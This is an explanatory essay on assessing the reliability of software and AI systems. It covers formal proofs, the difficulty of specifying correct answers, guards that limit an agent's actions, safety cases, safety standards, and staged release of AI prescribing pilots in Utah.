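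Leaving out a figure for software reliability can also lead engineers to improve the wrong part of a system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a system in which a software component and a mechanical part back each other up, while a third part has no backup. The mechanical part fails with probability 10⁻² and the third part with probability 10⁻⁵. Engineers without a figure for the software often enter an implausibly low one, such as 10⁻³¹. The third part then seems to cause practically every failure, so they work on improving it. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the pair fails with probability 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as the third part, and they should work on the pair instead.

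Both sides accept that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour before a system enters service. The case for relying on the development process is weaker for AI than for aviation, because no method of training models has a 30-year safety record. The objection to treating trials as independent, like coin tosses, is weak for a classifier that processes each image separately and much stronger for an agent that remembers its earlier work.

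### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof can support a claim about every possible input, including those that nobody has tested. Engineers write down their assumptions, A, about the inputs and the machine, and a specification, S, that the output must satisfy. If f is the program, the proof shows that

for every input x, if A(x) is true, then S(x, f(x)) is true

A small program called a proof checker verifies each step of a proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs well suited to language models. If a model invents a false step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again, so nobody needs to trust the model.

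Proofs used to take too much work for most software. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. AI has changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the length of the proofs at a billion lines, far more than people could read.

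According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs are limited to 239 entry points, where test programs feed data into the libraries, and to inputs under 64 MB. For any such input, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs under that limit has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

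But the property is much weaker than correctness. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. The seL4 proof covers more because its specification describes what the operating system's core should do, but the core is small and its designers could specify its behavior exactly.

The guarantee for the libraries also applies only to a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux, so it may not hold if the real machine behaves differently. Checking compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, but the proof then covers only that compiled version. The more widely used x86 processors need a different compiled version and are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers an x86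 program's behaviour from start to finish.

As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on what people choose to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a developer at Anthropic who asked an AI model to formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs. But it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own formal model and specification.

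A proof doesn't translate directly into nines. If the proof and its assumptions hold, the program never breaks the specification. If they don't, Littlewood and Strigini note, the failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. They therefore treat proof as evidence that a program may be perfect in the stated respect, and this makes later tests much more informative. Suppose an assessor has confidence c that the program is perfect, and it then handles n demands without a failure. The probability that it fails on the next demand is at most about

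(1 − c) / (c × e × n)

where e is 2.718. The limit holds whatever the failure rate of an imperfect program, because one that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails rarely is unlikely to fail next time. With 90 percent confidence and 1,000 clean demands, the limit is 4 in 100,000, or 4.4 nines. Without the proof, an assessor who started from ignorance would expect about 1 in 1,000.

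The 90 percent figure needs evidence, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected data on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

### Why a right answer is hard to specify

A proof needs a specification in exact mathematical terms. That is easy to write for "the list is in ascending order" but not for "the scene contains a pedestrian", because an image is a grid of numbers and nobody has a formula that picks out the grids that show pedestrians. The formula would have to include a child half hidden by a parked car and exclude a life-size advertisement. It would itself be a pedestrian detector, and its error rate would still have to be measured. Some images don't contain enough information to decide, since a few dark pixels could be a person or a bin.

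"The answer is right" has the same problem. Whether an assistant has explained a refund policy correctly depends on the policy, the customer's circumstances and what the customer meant. Exceptions include arithmetic and chess moves, which a short program can check.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, lists specification among seven main challenges in certifying machine learning. Specification is difficult because developers usually choose machine learning for tasks that they cannot easily reduce to rules.

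### Guards around an unverified model

Engineers don't need to specify the right answer if they can specify which actions are unacceptable. They can put a small conventional program, called a guard, between the model and the outside world to block those actions. For example, a guard for a refund agent might block any refund that exceeds the customer's payment or would take the day's total above $5,000. The agent can still pay the wrong customer, but its refunds cannot cost the company more than $5,000 a day, however bad the model is.

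If the model proposes an unacceptable action with probability m per request, and the guard lets such an action through with probability g, the system fails in this way with probability

m × g

If m is 1 in 1,000 and g is 1 in 10,000, the combined failure rate is 1 in 10 million, or seven nines of reliability. Supporting the two figures separately takes about 3,000 clean trials of the model and 30,000 of the guard, while testing the whole system would take 30 million. The figure for g must hold for the unacceptable actions this model proposes, since a guard that stops ordinary mistakes may miss strange ones. If engineers can prove that the guard stops every unacceptable action, the reliability claim no longer depends on the model.

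In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no examples at the time. A spending limit is a very small, well-understood problem. The proof checker in Anthropic's project is also a guard, because it rejects invalid proofs however often Claude produces them.

Engineers can also test some guards on every possible input. Ashmore reports running 320 test cases a second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no inputs has 134 million possible inputs. At that speed, a 32-core computer could test them all in about four hours. Adding two more 8-bit numbers would raise the time to 27 years. For larger programs, Ashmore suggests testing every input on which the guard has to act, if there are only a few million.

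A guard can support the claim only if every action goes through it. An agent that also holds the password to the payment system can bypass the limit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes that on platforms where bank staff build their own agents, software should make forbidden actions impossible instead of relying on a written rule alone.

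The guard also needs reliable information. If it uses the agent's report of what the customer paid, one mistake in that report makes both fail, so the guard should read the payment record directly. On the 737 MAX, an automatic function adjusted the aircraft's trim using a sensor that measures the angle of the airflow. Daniels and Tudor explain that when the sensor failed, the requirements led the software to apply full nose-down trim.

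Blocking an action also has to be safe. A refund can wait until a person reviews it, but an aircraft that has just landed has to brake. An Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993 could use its spoilers and reverse thrust only when both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight, which delayed their deployment and contributed to the aircraft running off the end of the runway.

Cars are a hard case for all these reasons. A guard that brakes for pedestrians has to detect them, which brings back the problem of specifying what counts as a pedestrian. A laser scanner can measure the distance to whatever is ahead without identifying it, and a simple formula gives the stopping distance. But a guard that only compares these distances may brake for a drifting plastic bag, and sudden braking on a freeway can cause a crash. A second learned model that tells bags from people would reduce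 the false alarms, but the guard would no longer be small or verifiable, and it might miss the same pedestrians as the first model.

### Safety cases and the confidence they deserve

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones until each has evidence that people can examine. A short case for the refund agent might claim that wrong refunds cost the company at most $5,000 a day because a guard enforces that limit.

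| What has to be true | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund goes through the guard | A review of the agent's permissions, and attempts to bypass the guard | 95% |
| The guard never allows more than $5,000 a day | A formal proof, and tests on the real payment system | 99% |
| The guard's record of earlier refunds is complete | A year of comparisons with bank statements | 96% |

The doubts add up to 10 percent, so confidence in the whole argument is at least 90 percent, whether or not the doubts are independent. If the case rested on ten such claims, each with 95 percent confidence, the guaranteed minimum would be only 50 percent. Most of these percentages are also judgments rather than calculations, including the 95 percent based on a review of permissions.

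Doubt about the argument also limits how many nines it can support. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious estimate that assumes the system always fails if an assumption is false. If we have 95 percent confidence in an argument that the failure probability is 10⁻⁴, the expected failure probability is then about 5 percent. This estimate is usually too pessimistic, because a false assumption rarely makes every demand fail, and even a few successful trials would show that some demands succeed. But if the false assumption concerns the grader or the mix of demands, the trials may appear successful even if the system often fails in use.

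In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) build safety cases around numerical claims. They divide a target for the whole system among its components, then estimate the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input. The estimate combines the operational profile (how likely each input is in use) with tests of how often the classifier mislabels slight variations of an input. They applied the approach to simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. The estimate depends on an accurate operational profile, which is much easier to produce for a survey robot than for a general-purpose assistant.

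Hsu and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents in finance. Each "profile" is a claim that an agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. Each part of the claim comes with tests that could prove it false. For instance, if a bank says that staff approve every important action, the claim fails when the logs show them approving everything without real review. Failing a safety minimum blocks the profile however well the agent performs on average, and a model update or a new tool can void it.

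### What standards ask for in place of a rate

Most requirements in safety standards concern how developers build and check a system. IEC 61508 also recommends statistical testing, and one of its annexes lists how many demands a system needs to handle without failure for each safety integrity level. But Daniels and Tudor note that the annex is guidance, not a requirement.

According to Daniels and Tudor, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency told a meeting that it would not accept evidence of a good process as the only protection against an error that disables all of an aircraft's flight controls. It wanted a further safeguard in the design. The agency never formally issued the document that set out this position, and Daniels and Tudor dispute the research behind it.

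Machine learning fits these standards badly. In conventional software, reviewers can trace the instructions back to a requirement. Delseny and colleagues point out that a learned model's behaviour comes mainly from its training data. Their list of challenges suggests that a developer would instead have to show that the data represent the conditions of use, that small changes to the input don't unduly change the answer, that people can understand why the model gave that answer, and that the rest of the system can handle the model's errors. The list also includes probabilistic assessment, so a move to machine learning may bring numbers back into standards that had avoided them. They consider only models that stop learning before they enter service.

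Finance has no agreed standard for AI agents yet. Hsu and colleagues report that the guidance on model risk that American bank regulators issued in April 2026 leaves out generative and agentic AI.

### Staged release

Littlewood and Strigini suggested that when nobody can demonstrate the required reliability in advance, some systems could enter service under a less strict requirement, with an openly made decision about how much risk is acceptable. A staged release follows this idea by starting with few users and close supervision, then adding users and reducing supervision as evidence accumulates.

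Utah is using staged release for AI prescriptions. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had approved an AI system from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages. The last column of the table gives the upper limit on the error rate, at 95 percent confidence, if the physicians find no errors.

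| Patients | What physicians do | Limit after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve each prescription before the patient receives it | 3.0% |
| Up to 500 | Review decisions daily, after the AI has issued the prescriptions | 0.6% |
| Later patients | Review a sample every week | Depends on the size of the sample |

A clean record is unlikely if every disagreement counts as an error. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations. At exactly 96 percent, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is 1.7 percent. Many disagreements may be about which of two suitable creams is better, so the pilot's definition of error needs to separate these from harmful prescriptions. Reviewers can also miss errors. If they caught only half, a clean record for 500 patients would support an upper limit of 1.2 percent on the error rate.

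An error rate of 0.6 percent would be alarming for chemotherapy, but it may be acceptable in this acne pilot because the system treats only adults, excludes severe cases, offers no oral drugs and can choose only from preapproved treatments. The preapproved list limits the harm a wrong choice can do, so the pilot doesn't need many nines to be reasonably safe.

An earlier Utah pilot lets Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1.2 percent after 250 patients and 0.24 percent after all 1,250. But 1,250 patients spread evenly over 192 drugs is fewer than seven per drug, so reviewers could easily miss a fault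 that affects only one drug. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a stricter rule, under which physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs and about 10 percent of prescriptions after that. If the first 250 in a class had no errors, the upper limit for that class would be 1.2 percent.

The size of each stage determines how much harm an undetected fault can do. At the limit given by the rule of three, the next N demands after n clean ones would include an average of

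3N / n

failures. A stage that doubles total use therefore risks about three failures, and one that multiplies it by ten risks about 27. Starting from 100 demands, a developer who doubles total use each time passes 30,000 after nine stages, while one who multiplies it by ten needs only three. In Utah, 10,000 further patients after 500 clean cases could mean up to 60 wrong prescriptions.

A staged release has an advantage over laboratory testing because the demands are real, but the first users may still differ from later ones. For instance, people who sign up early for an acne app may be younger or have simpler cases.

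In the last stage, evidence accumulates only as fast as people review decisions. If Utah's physicians checked 50 prescriptions a week and found no errors, they would need 60 weeks to support a claim of three nines, but the pilot lasts one year.
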